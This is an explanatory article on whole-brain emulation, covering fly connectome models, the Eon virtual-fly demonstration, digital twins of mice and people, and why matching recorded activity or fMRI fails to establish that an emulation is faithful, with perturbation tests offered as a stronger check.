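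The team tested three kinds of prediction: which neurons respond to a taste, which ones make the fly extend its proboscis when activated, and which ones the fly needs to extend it. They checked the first kind with calcium imaging and the other two with optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off with a laser. Some results came from the team's earlier experiments and some were new.

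| Prediction about feeding | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten known cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of the ten makes MN9 fire | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing five of them weakens MN9's response to sugar by over a fifth | 3 of 5 |
| Two cell types respond to water | 2 of 2 |
| Silencing six cell types weakens the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Silencing five other cell types does not | 4 of 5 |
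| Whether activating each of 106 cell types lifts the proboscis | 101 of 106 |

Press reports have given the model's accuracy as 91 or 95 percent. The 91 percent figure is from the paper and is the share of 164 predictions that agreed with experiments. The 95 percent figure probably refers to the screen of 106 cell types alone, where 101 predictions were correct. Neither figure is the share of the fly's neurons or behaviours that the model gets right.

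The screen also inflates the model's apparent accuracy. Only 14 of the 106 cell types lifted the proboscis, so always predicting "no" would have scored 87 percent. The model's detection of 10 of the 14, with only one false alarm, is more informative. Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84 percent without the screen.

Some of the correct predictions were far from obvious. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to weak salt. In the model they inhibited feeding, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal, and living flies then behaved the same way. The team also tested a circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed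 this. This difference could not have been predicted from the two synapse counts alone, because it depends on the rest of the wiring. The response to sugar also depends on the wider wiring. It reached MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones.

However, the model is a poor copy of a fly's ongoing brain activity. Its neurons are silent without input, and even when the sugar neurons fire 200 times a second, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons respond. The team does not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

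The silence of the model's neurons also explains some of its wrong predictions. Activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, presumably because Phantom inhibits neurons that were inhibiting others. In the model, the neurons that Phantom inhibits are already silent, so activating Phantom changes nothing. The model also failed to predict the role of a cell type called Usnea, which may act through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model omits. Blocking a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides had the same effect on feeding as silencing Usnea.

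### A re-run, and a test on smell

In the preprint *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, independent researcher Asis (2026) re-ran the model on a newer version of the connectome and checked it against 13 of the original results. The model reproduced 8 fully and 3 partly, and failed on 2, but Asis had modified it by dropping every connection with fewer than five synapses and reversing the sign of 44 neurons' outputs. He ran only 5 of the 13 tests with the weak connections included and the original signs restored. The model passed 4 and failed the fifth by an amount within the usual variation between runs. The preprint gives little reason to doubt the original results, but it isn't a full replication.

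The test on smell is more damaging. Asis stimulated eight odour channels one at a time and recorded which projection neurons, the cells that carry smell signals deeper into the brain, responded to each. He measured the overlap between two odours by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons that respond to both divided by the number that respond to either. Before he reversed the 44 signs, the average was 0.961, so the model responded to all eight odours in almost the same way.

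Asis traces the failure to the 44 neurons. In a living fly, some of the excitation that spreads between odour channels travels through direct electrical coupling, which the electron microscope images don't show and the model can't represent. Reversing the signs cut the overlap to 0.057 but left too few neurons active in the next layer, so he also multiplied the connections into that layer by eight. The model, which does well on taste and touch, therefore needed two manual corrections before it could tell smells apart.

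Including or leaving out weak connections can also change a conclusion. Asis trained the model to associate an odour with punishment and then measured the neurons that promote avoidance. These neurons' response to the odour rose by 4.2 spikes a second with the weak connections in place and by 0.1 without them. He also tried to repeat another group's simulation, in which sugar activated roughly 200 of the 307 dopamine neurons that signal reward. In his version at most 17 responded, possibly because of a setting that the other group's paper doesn't specify.

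### Wiring plus training

Neurons differ in their electrical properties, although it is convenient to model them as identical. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead searched for values of the neurons' unknown properties that made the network detect motion, as the real circuit does.

The team's network of the fly visual system has 45,669 neurons of 64 cell types and about 1.5 million connections. They pieced the wiring together from partial scans and repeated it across the visual field, so it is a template rather than a copy of one fly's brain. Neurons of the same type share their properties, which leaves 734 parameters to fit. The team trained 50 versions of the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. They then compared the ten best with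 measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Many neurons in this system respond more strongly either when light increases (ON) or when it decreases (OFF). Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the networks' median prediction was correct for all 32. The best single network was correct for 30, while random guessing would be correct for about 16. The networks also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the cell types that respond to particular directions of motion.

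The team then removed the training and the detailed wiring one at a time. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns still predicted the ON and OFF preferences well, but they predicted direction preferences poorly. Trained networks with only a coarse wiring diagram that showed which cell types connect, but not which neurons, predicted activity poorly. Accurate predictions overall therefore required both detailed wiring and training, but the result for the 32 cell types came mostly from the wiring and the signs of the connections.

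Good performance on the task was only a weak sign that a network worked like a fly. The 50 networks fell into three groups by how their T4c cells, one kind of T4 cell, responded. In the first group, these cells preferred upward motion, as they do in living flies, and the average error on the task was 5.297. In the second, they preferred downward motion, and the error was 5.316, less than half a percent higher. In the third, they had no preference, and the error was 5.357. One recording from a T4c cell in a living fly is enough to rule out the second and third groups.

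How far wiring determines activity also depends on how sparse it is. The team tested this on small artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, where the true activity of every neuron is known. Using only a list of which neurons were connected, they recovered the activity with a median correlation of 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 percent did. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. This is encouraging for emulation because real brains are sparsely wired, and a scan can show how many synapses connect two neurons, which gives a rough estimate of connection strength.

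### The fly "upload" of March 2026

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video of the company's virtual fly following a taste towards pieces of banana, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The claim immediately drew millions of views, according to the Carboncopies Foundation. On 10 March, Eon published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which makes much more modest claims.

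The developers had combined existing parts. The brain model came from Shiu, who was on Eon's team, and colleagues, and the visual system came from Lappalainen and colleagues. The body was NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of a fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the software converted events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updated the brain model, read out a few of its neurons and moved the body. Two kinds of neuron steered the fly and a third set its forward speed. Others triggered grooming, and MN9 triggered feeding. The leg movements came from controllers that had learned to imitate real flies.

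Eon Systems acknowledges many limitations in its fly demonstration. The demonstration used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and the developers chose by hand how strongly each one affected movement. The company calls the visual system's activity "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The company also warns against taking the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

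The Carboncopies Foundation objected that such a body hides the brain's mistakes. It argued that even a random number generator, or a model of another animal's brain, could have produced similar behaviour, and that the virtual world may have been so simple that only one action was correct at each moment. The glowing neurons displayed beside the fly were also misleading, because they belonged to the visual model, not the one that controlled the body.

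Eon Systems says its approach is like predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The approach is reasonable if the right neurons operate the controls at the right times, and the earlier feeding and grooming experiments give some reason to think they do. But those experiments were done before the model had a body, and the video adds almost no evidence because it doesn't compare the virtual fly's neurons or movements with those of a living fly. A useful control would be to replace the brain model with noise and count how often the virtual fly still reached the food.

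More demonstrations followed in September 2026, after the release of a connectome that covers a male fly's whole central nervous system. Enthusiasts connected it to video games and a robot. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the projects whose code its author could find and concluded that most did not run the full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. In the project named in the title, a fly plays a rhythm game, but the project's creator said that it was overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others. In some other projects, a flexible controller trained on top of the connectome could produce most of the behaviour. The new connectome does include the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which might let modellers replace some of the hand-chosen links between brain and body with real ones.

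### Predicting activity in worms, fish and mice

The fly models described so far did not learn from recordings of neural activity. Another approach is to train a network on recordings and test whether it predicts new ones. The researchers in the imaginary example made copy B this way.

In a 2024 study described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Simeon and colleagues pooled calcium imaging from 284 roundworms (*C. elegans*), trained artificial networks on the first half of each recording, and tested them on the second half. The networks accurately predicted activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, but they had no sensory input and produced no behaviour. A wiring diagram, or connectome, may not be enough to do better. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the connectome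 did not predict, because neurons also release signalling molecules outside their synapses.

The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (ZAPBench) is a shared test of how well models forecast the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in the brain of one larval zebrafish. The first models beat naive forecasts but left clear room for improvement. Researchers are also mapping the wiring of the same fish, so later models will be able to use both wiring and activity. An emulation of an individual would need this combination, and Zanichelli and colleagues call data sets that align structure and function from one animal exceptionally rare.

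The best-known models of this kind in mice are digital twins, which are models fitted to a particular individual. Stanford University's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (2025) describes how a team recorded over 900 minutes of activity from the visual cortex of eight mice as they watched action films such as *Mad Max*. The researchers trained a core network on the pooled recordings, then adapted it to each mouse with a little more training. The twins closely predicted how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos and to still images, which were not in the training data. The team scored the predictions for each neuron by normalised correlation.

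One mouse's twin could also predict where neurons were located, although the team had trained it only on their activity. The researchers could check these predictions because the work was part of MICrONS, a project that mapped the visual areas of the mouse brain in unprecedented detail, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. The map covers a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons.

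The twin's predictions are impressive, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation because it doesn't reproduce the mouse's wiring. Most of its training used pooled data, so its accuracy depends largely on what the eight mice have in common.

Other teams build the anatomy into their models first and leave the comparison with real brains for later. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports on a simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. One of its makers called it a technical milestone. The simulation shows that a computer can run a model of this size, but it isn't evidence that the model's activity resembles that of any particular mouse.

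### Models of human brains

The largest brain model by neuron count, from Fudan University, has 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Its makers report that its simulated fMRI signals correlated highly with those of a resting person. They also had it perform an image-evaluation task.

The model has about 49.5 trillion parameters, far more than any scan could determine. Scanning a volunteer for ten hours, with 100,000 points in the brain measured once a second, would give 3.6 billion measurements, or one for every 14,000 parameters. Many of these would be nearly redundant because neighbouring points behave alike. Almost everything in the model must therefore come from anatomy and general rules rather than from the volunteer's recorded activity.

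Smaller models are easier to fit. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports on personal brain models of 6,986 people in 16 countries. Each model has 90 brain regions, each with a population of excitatory neurons and a population of inhibitory ones. The researchers adjusted each model until its simulated signals resembled the person's resting-state fMRI.

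They then compared personal models with group models for 2,018 of the participants. The personal models agreed with the recorded activity 12 percent better on average, and only 19 people saw no improvement. The researchers also compared the fitted excitability of each region with its volume of grey matter, which they had not used in the fitting. The average correlation was 0.266, or about 7 percent of the variance, so the fit did pick up something real about individuals, but not much. Since the personal models were only 12 percent better, a group model already reproduces much of what a personal model does, without any information about the particular person.

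A much larger data set may be coming. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) reports that the Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced on 2 November 2026, plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, an average of 140 hours each. The project will use fMRI with a powerful 7-tesla magnet, along with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that neural activity produces outside the head and can follow much faster changes than fMRI can. The researchers intend to train one large network on all the data.

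The project has no model to score yet, and The Transmitter notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility. If the mouse work is a guide, so much data from each person could allow very good predictions of that person's scans. The data would not allow predictions of single neurons, because neither method can measure them.

### Why a match to fMRI says little about an individual

An fMRI signal at one point in the brain depends, very roughly, on the average activity of the neurons around it. For N neurons with firing rates x₁ to x_N, the average is

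y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

A cubic millimetre contains 50,000 neurons, so this is one equation with 50,000 unknowns. If some neurons fire more and others fire less by the same total amount, y stays the same. For example, some neurons in one cubic millimetre of the woman's cortex might respond to her sister's face, and equally many others to a stranger's. An emulation that swapped the two groups could mistake her sister for the stranger and still produce the same signal.

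Random errors also vanish in the average. Suppose that every neuron in a copy fires at the wrong rate, with a typical error of 5 spikes a second, and that the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. The typical error in the average is then only

5 / √50,000 ≈ 0.02 spikes a second

which would hardly affect the scan. The copy could be badly wrong about every neuron and match the scan almost perfectly. Timing is lost in a similar way, because the slow blood response barely registers the order in which neurons fire within a second.

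The averaging formula is itself a simplification. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, explain that modellers generally need an "observation model", equations that convert simulated neural activity into a simulated scan. A mistake in those equations could compensate for a mistake in the simulated neurons. The researchers defend coarse models for questions that don't require reproducing each spike, such as how an anaesthetic changes the state of the whole brain. But they conclude that large-scale agreement "does not identify a unique molecular cause".

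More scanning time doesn't solve this problem. Repeating a stimulus only gives a more precise value for the same average. For each cubic millimetre, a new stimulus adds one new average but also 50,000 new firing rates to explain.

Researchers would have to get the missing detail from elsewhere. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. The review argues that measurement limits a digital twin's fidelity more than computing power does, and proposes combining microscope maps of small pieces of tissue, statistical maps of cell types and wiring over larger areas, and MRI scans of the individual. If researchers built such a model of the woman while she was alive, its large-scale layout would come from her brain, but its fine wiring would come mostly from other people's. The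 model would be closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's species-generic emulation than to an emulation of her, however well it matched her scans.

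## Can a model match the recorded activity and still be wrong?

A model could reproduce every recorded spike and still have the wrong mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same activity. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. Recording every neuron separately would avoid the averaging that limits fMRI, but it would not solve this problem.

A model can match the recorded activity and still have the wrong parameters, even if it contains only one neuron. In the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, input drives the voltage through the product R·I, the membrane's resistance times the incoming current. If the current comes from a synapse of strength w, the voltage depends on R and w only through their product. A neuron with twice the resistance, half the synaptic strength and the same τ therefore has the same voltage at every moment, and no recording of normal activity can distinguish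 the two. An experimenter can distinguish them by injecting the same small current into both neurons, bypassing the synapse, because the voltage of the one with the higher resistance will move twice as far from rest.

The best-known demonstration in a circuit comes from the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons. It generates the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts one after another, driving contractions of the foregut. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and neuron properties. Versions with widely different settings produced virtually indistinguishable activity.

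Living circuits vary in the same way. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* notes that in both mammals and crustaceans, circuits with nearly identical activity can differ several-fold in their conductances, which measure how easily current flows through ion channels and synapses. The paper attributes this to ion channels with overlapping effects. Matching the rhythm more strictly doesn't remove the variety. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes model pyloric circuits selected for similar burst timing, in which 7 of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94 percent of their allowed ranges.

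A copy may therefore work without the exact value of every parameter, but circuits tolerate some errors better than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that 100 model circuits with similar output tolerated changes in synaptic conductances better than changes in intrinsic conductances, which are those of the neuron's own ion channels. A scan of the wiring reveals a good deal about synapses but very little about ion channels, so in this circuit it would be least informative about the parameters that matter most.

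### What the wiring and a few recordings can settle

The team building copy A would have the woman's connectome as well as her recordings. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how far a connectome narrows the range of possible models. They used pairs of artificial networks, with a "teacher" standing in for the brain and a "student" as the model of it. The student has the same connections as the teacher but different neuron and synapse properties, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. The researchers then train the student to reproduce the teacher's activity.

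*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that a "student" network with the same wiring as a "teacher" network, performing the same task, often had different dynamics. When the researchers fitted the student to recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its dynamics agreed with the teacher's. It also predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance, including in tests on two circuits from the fly connectome.

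Knowing the wiring may let a few recordings constrain a model well because it leaves far fewer unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million connection strengths. If the wiring fixes those and each neuron has two unknown properties, only 2,000 unknowns remain. The neurons also drive one another, so a recording from one carries information about the properties of many others. Without the wiring, a partial recording constrains the model much less, and a model fitted to it can acquire stable patterns of activity that the real network doesn't have.

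The result depends on the student having error-free wiring and equations of the same form as the teacher's, and on the recordings coming from the network whose wiring it has. Researchers can meet these conditions when the student and teacher are both computer programs. A scan of a real brain will contain mistakes, and some signals, such as the neuropeptides missing from the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, travel by routes that a connectome leaves out. If the student's equations have no term for such a signal, fitting them to more recordings can't correct the omission and can only push other parameters to wrong values that compensate for it.

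The theory can also indicate which neurons are most worth recording. That would be useful in humans, since one probe reaches only about one in a billion of the brain's neurons. Nobody has shown that such a small sample would be enough.

### Testing the scores on networks with known mechanisms

If degeneracy is common, a good similarity score might not show which of several models is right. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) starts from the observation that artificial networks with very different designs predict recordings from the macaque visual cortex almost equally well. In three of the four visual areas examined, the standard deviation of the networks' scores was below 0.03. Either the designs are about equally good models of the brain, or the scores don't reflect how much they differ in quality.

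To find out, they used an artificial network as a stand-in for the brain. They chose it from six vision networks, recorded 3,000 of its units while it processed images of objects, and checked which of the six designs scored best. With one exception, the candidate with the same design as the stand-in had different random starting weights, so it was not an exact copy.

Linear regression, which predicts each unit from a weighted combination of the candidate's units, usually identified the right design, but it identified a wrong one for several layers of three of the networks. When ResNet18, in which signals only flow forward, stood in for the brain, the best match could be CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. A neuroscientist relying on the score would then have wrongly concluded that the "brain" contained feedback loops.

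CKA, which compares the overall geometry of responses, ranked the right design first every time, but some wrong designs scored nearly as high. This happened even in the exceptional case where the right candidate had exactly the same weights as the stand-in. The near-tie is the study's most worrying result for emulation, because a network with identical weights is as faithful as a copy can be. A unit-by-unit comparison would have shown a perfect match.

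The test was also easier than a real one because it involved no noise and the correct design was always among the candidates. Han and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how well these methods could identify a brain's architecture.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the scores more directly. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until its similarity score with recordings from monkeys was close to 1. During this process, they trained a decoder, a simple classifier, to read facts about the experiment from the synthetic data. In one experiment, for example, the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion, and the decoder's task was to identify which.

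Some scores approached 1 while this information was still partly missing. CKA was among the worst, along with linear regression without the usual safeguards against overfitting, but even some regression methods with safeguards had this problem. The score needed for a good match also varied between data sets. Angular Procrustes is a measure that rotates one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible. In one data set, a score of about 0.5 on this measure was enough for the decoder to recover most of the information, but in another the score had to be above 0.8.

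The explanation for CKA is that components of the activity with large variance dominate it. Suppose a population's activity consists of two independent components with 90 and 10 percent of the variance, and a model reproduces only the larger one. The CKA between them is

0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.994

although the model lacks the smaller component completely. If that component distinguishes attention to colour from attention to motion, the model has lost what the experiment was about. Angular Procrustes would give it about 0.8. Faint signals matter in an emulation too, since a memory could easily contribute less to the variance of cortical activity than the person's level of alertness does.

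This experiment shows that synthetic data optimised for a score can do well on it without any mechanism behind them. In some cases the optimised data even encoded the task better than the monkeys' neurons did. The experiment doesn't show that the scores of ordinary brain models, which do have mechanisms, are meaningless.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how much networks trained on the same task differ (their degeneracy) instead of testing the scores. They trained 3,400 small networks on four tasks, such as remembering the latest signal on several channels or tracking position from speed and direction. Networks that started from different random weights could perform equally well and still differ internally. The team compared the networks' dynamics, weights (after matching units to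 make each pair of networks as similar as possible) and behaviour when a trial or a delay lasted twice as long as in training.

On harder tasks, the networks' dynamics and their responses to the longer trials became more alike, but their weights became less alike. Using larger networks, or penalising complicated connectivity during training, made all three more alike.

A person can do far more than any of these networks, so the study gives some reason to expect that a copy matching everything the woman can do would have dynamics like hers, but no reason to expect that it would have the same wiring. Someone who cares only about cognitive function could accept different wiring, provided the copy keeps working in untested situations. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, however, the copy is an emulation only if it has the right rule of change.

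### An emulation tuned to raise its own score

A scan leaves many properties of neurons unknown, so the builders of copy A would probably have to adjust those properties until the copy's activity resembled the woman's. Part of the resulting score would be luck. If 1,000 candidate settings are equally good and measurement noise gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.02, the best-scoring candidate will typically score about 0.065 above the average by chance.

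Testing on new recordings made under the same conditions would remove that bonus, which is why researchers hold some data back, but it would not remove degeneracy. The two neurons with the same R·w match in every recording of normal activity, so a model built with the wrong one would pass every such test. Holding out a whole film tests more than holding out one minute of a film used for fitting, but the circuit stays in its normal working state in both cases.

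Reporting several scores adds less evidence than it seems to, because the scores aren't independent. Cloos and colleagues tuned synthetic data to two measures at once and found, for one data set, that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, so a team that had achieved the first would learn nothing from the second. However, a team that tuned for CKA could still score low on Procrustes.

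A match is stronger evidence for a model when little in the model could be adjusted to produce it. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues, for example, had only one adjustable number. Lappalainen and colleagues adjusted far more numbers in their model, but not to fit neural recordings, so its agreement with recordings was still informative. Copy B was trained on the same recordings it is compared with, so its similarity to them is evidence only that the training worked.

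### Scrambled connectomes

Researchers can also check a result by deliberately breaking the model. For example, they can scramble a fly model's wiring and see whether it still produces the same fly-like behavior. The scrambled version is a null model, and what researchers can learn from it depends on what the scrambling leaves intact.

The most common way to build a null model is to swap connections between neurons. If neuron a connects to b and c connects to d, the program makes a connect to d and c connect to b. After many swaps, each neuron has as many incoming and outgoing connections as before, but with different partners. If the real network outperforms this null model, that suggests the result depends on which neurons connect to which. Outperforming a completely random network is much weaker evidence, because the random network also lacks the real one's highly connected neurons. A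 stricter method swaps partners only within classes of cell, which tests whether the exact partners matter beyond which classes connect.

*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026) applied such a series of null models to a fruit fly larva. It compared a model with 2,825 neurons and no fitted properties with 1,000 rewired versions that kept each neuron's number of connections and total outgoing strength. Rewiring mostly preserved how strongly the network amplified activity and how many independent patterns it could sustain, but it changed the route that activity took. Input through a few neurons spread to a fifth of the real network and two thirds of a rewired one, and this difference persisted when connections were swapped only within cell classes. The mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning, also had an outsized weight in the network's dominant patterns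 only with the real wiring. These are properties of the model, and Therianos does not claim that they hold in a living larva.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) tested the behaviour of a model of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord with 172,433 neurons. The team kept the parameters of Shiu's model unchanged and put the new model in a simulated body, NeuroMechFly. The simulated fly had to find 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls. It reached 95 percent of them on average with the real wiring, and 18 percent with rewired connections. When the team replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached only 2 percent, so it had been responding to odours and not just following a lucky path. The Eon demonstration lacked this kind of control.

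The team also stimulated 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, and judged the results by criteria written down beforehand. Seven pathways met their criterion with the real wiring and failed it when rewired. Some of the others showed what a connectome leaves out. For instance, the escape neuron couldn't drive the jump muscle's motor neuron until the team added an electrical connection by hand.

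The advantage of the real wiring has also disappeared under a fairer comparison. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) used the network that Lappalainen's team had built. After five training steps, the real connectome had an error of 0.514 and a random network had an error of 0.698, but both had started from parameters already trained on the real connectome. When both started from the same random values, the gap disappeared. Training stopped after 10 steps, far too early to show how well either network would eventually perform. The rewired version was also only partly scrambled, because 250,000 swaps can move at most a third of its 1.5 million connections.

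| Result in the model | Real wiring | Rewired, same number of connections per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Largest one-step amplification relative to long-run gain (Therianos) | 1.325 | 1.309 |
| Share of the larval network that sparse input reaches (Therianos) | one fifth | two thirds |
| Mushroom body's share of the four leading patterns (Therianos) | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Odour sources reached (Minnick and colleagues) | 95% | 18% |
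| Error after five training steps from random values (Dhiman) | 0.516 | 0.517 |

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, identifies a more general problem. Modellers often adjust the unmeasured properties of neurons until the model with the real wiring works, then use the same values in the model with scrambled wiring without retuning them. Liu proves that choosing settings on which the real wiring scores well tends to make it look better even when wiring makes no difference. The remedy is to tune each model separately and allow only values that agree with independent measurements.

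The standard comparison can give a nearly equivalent circuit a worse score than a broken one. Liu reflected all the connections in Lappalainen's network, which is equivalent to turning the circuit by 180 degrees. The reflected network can do the task almost as well as the original if its parts and readout are adjusted to suit. With the original's parameters, however, its typical error rose from 5.25 to 7.01. A network whose connections Liu had shuffled, destroying the shape of its filters, had an error of 5.74.

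Some conclusions held in every version of the comparison. Wiring that keeps the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning in the model. The ring-shaped circuit that tracks the direction a fly is facing could hold a heading in the dark under 42 percent of the parameter settings tried, while fully rewired versions of it could not do so under any.

The connections from the mushroom body's Kenyon cells to its output neurons appeared to help the model retain what it had learned, because its accuracy was 0.09 higher than that of a shuffled version. This conclusion reversed too when Liu allowed only settings consistent with what is known about which Kenyon cells are most excitable, and the model's accuracy was 0.09 lower than the shuffled version's. With values implied by direct imaging of those cells, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only 1 of 120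 settings. Living flies learn with this wiring, so Liu concludes that the model is missing something, a fault that had been hidden by tuning the model until it worked.

All four studies are preprints, three by single authors, and their exact figures may change. The point about unequal tuning is more certain because it follows from the mathematics. That point is also relevant to Zhou and Hasler's *Representational geometry as a fidelity metric for connectome-constrained networks* (2026), which compares the geometry of responses in Lappalainen's trained networks before and after shuffling the weights. Liu lists this paper among the studies that don't check whether their result still holds when the unmeasured properties change.

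Testing whether a model captures a particular person requires a different null model. Almost any decent model of the woman should match her recordings better than a scrambled brain does, so her model should be compared with one of somebody else's brain, built and tuned in the same way. If that other model matches her recordings equally well, the match reflects what people have in common. Errors in the scan may make even this comparison difficult. Liu cites a preprint by Yad and Nabila in which two reconstructions of the fly's compass circuit could differ about as much as two flies do.

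### Perturbation as a test of mechanism

Defenders of brain models can reply that validation is still possible. Degenerate models agree under the conditions used to compare them, so researchers should test them under different ones. For example, the two neurons with the same R·w respond differently to an injected current.

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues tested this in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* with two artificial circuits. Each had two areas, A and B, of 250 spiking neurons. In one circuit, A drove B but received no input from it, while in the other the areas drove each other. They built the circuits so that each neuron had almost the same average activity in both. On about half the trials both areas became active, and on the rest both stayed quiet. Recordings of normal trials could hardly reveal whether B influenced A, but the difference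 could be detected by switching B off and observing A's activity.

The researchers then fitted models to recordings of normal trials from each circuit. One was a commonly used, generic recurrent network. The other included some facts about the cortex: its neurons spiked, each was either excitatory or inhibitory in all its connections, inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, and connections between areas were sparse. The researchers gave neither model information about whether the original circuit contained feedback.

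The generic network fit new normal trials slightly better than the biologically informed model did. The team then stimulated or silenced area B in the circuits and the models, without refitting the models, and compared how often area A became active. The generic network's predictions of the change in area A's activity were off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the biologically informed model. Choosing the model that best fit normal activity would therefore have meant choosing the one that predicted the effects of perturbations worse. The biologically informed model also predicted these effects better in recordings from mice performing a task.

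The team removed the facts one at a time to see which mattered. Separating excitatory from inhibitory neurons and restricting inhibition to its own area made the most difference, and spiking made little. These facts hold for mouse cortex in general, so researchers can build them into a model without measuring them in the individual mouse.

Disturbing living circuits also reveals hidden differences between them. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* reports that pyloric circuits with similar rhythms break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, researchers cut off the chemical signals that normally regulate the circuit, in a sample of 141. About 30 percent of the resulting activity no longer fitted the regular pattern, and the effects varied from animal to animal. By analogy, a copy with the wrong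 parameters might behave like the woman for years and then respond quite differently to a simulated fever or drug.

Perturbing a model can expose an error even when the model behaves successfully. Minnick's virtual fly found nearly every odour source, but stimulating its steering neuron DNa02 on one side increased the drive to the legs on that side. This turns the simulated body away from the stimulated side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

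### One person, before the scan

Researchers could test an emulation of one person's brain by comparing its predictions with her responses to films she had never seen, a night without sleep, an anaesthetic and magnetic pulses delivered through her skull. Each of these tests a part of the emulation that ordinary recordings miss. A model that predicted her responses to all of them would be much more credible than one that predicted only her resting activity.

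All of them act on very large numbers of neurons at once, though, and non-surgical recordings also average over large numbers. If two errors cancel within a cubic millimetre of cortex, they may still cancel when a pulse stimulates the whole region. More precise tests would take too long. Stimulating each of her 86 billion neurons once, at one a second, would take about 2,700 years, and the results wouldn't always predict how pairs of neurons behave. Optogenetics would also require genetically modifying her brain.

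The experiments that best distinguish between candidate models are those on which the models disagree. Sourmpis and colleagues show that researchers can use a fitted model to identify the few dozen neurons whose stimulation would most affect behaviour, and they can use Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory to rank neurons to record. But the detailed model of the woman would exist only after the destructive scan, so researchers would have to choose their experiments beforehand, using a rough model from MRI or models of other people. After the scan they could run no more experiments on her brain, and any result they used to correct the copy could no longer serve as an independent test of it.

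Much of the evidence would therefore have to come from animals. A team could record a mouse's responses to hundreds of precise perturbations, scan its brain, build an emulation from the scan and a separate set of recordings, and check whether the emulation predicted the responses. Doing this with many mice would show how often the method works and what kinds of error it makes, but nobody has done it with even one. A good record would still be evidence about the method, and applying it to the woman would assume that the method scales up to a human brain and that nothing went wrong with her scan.

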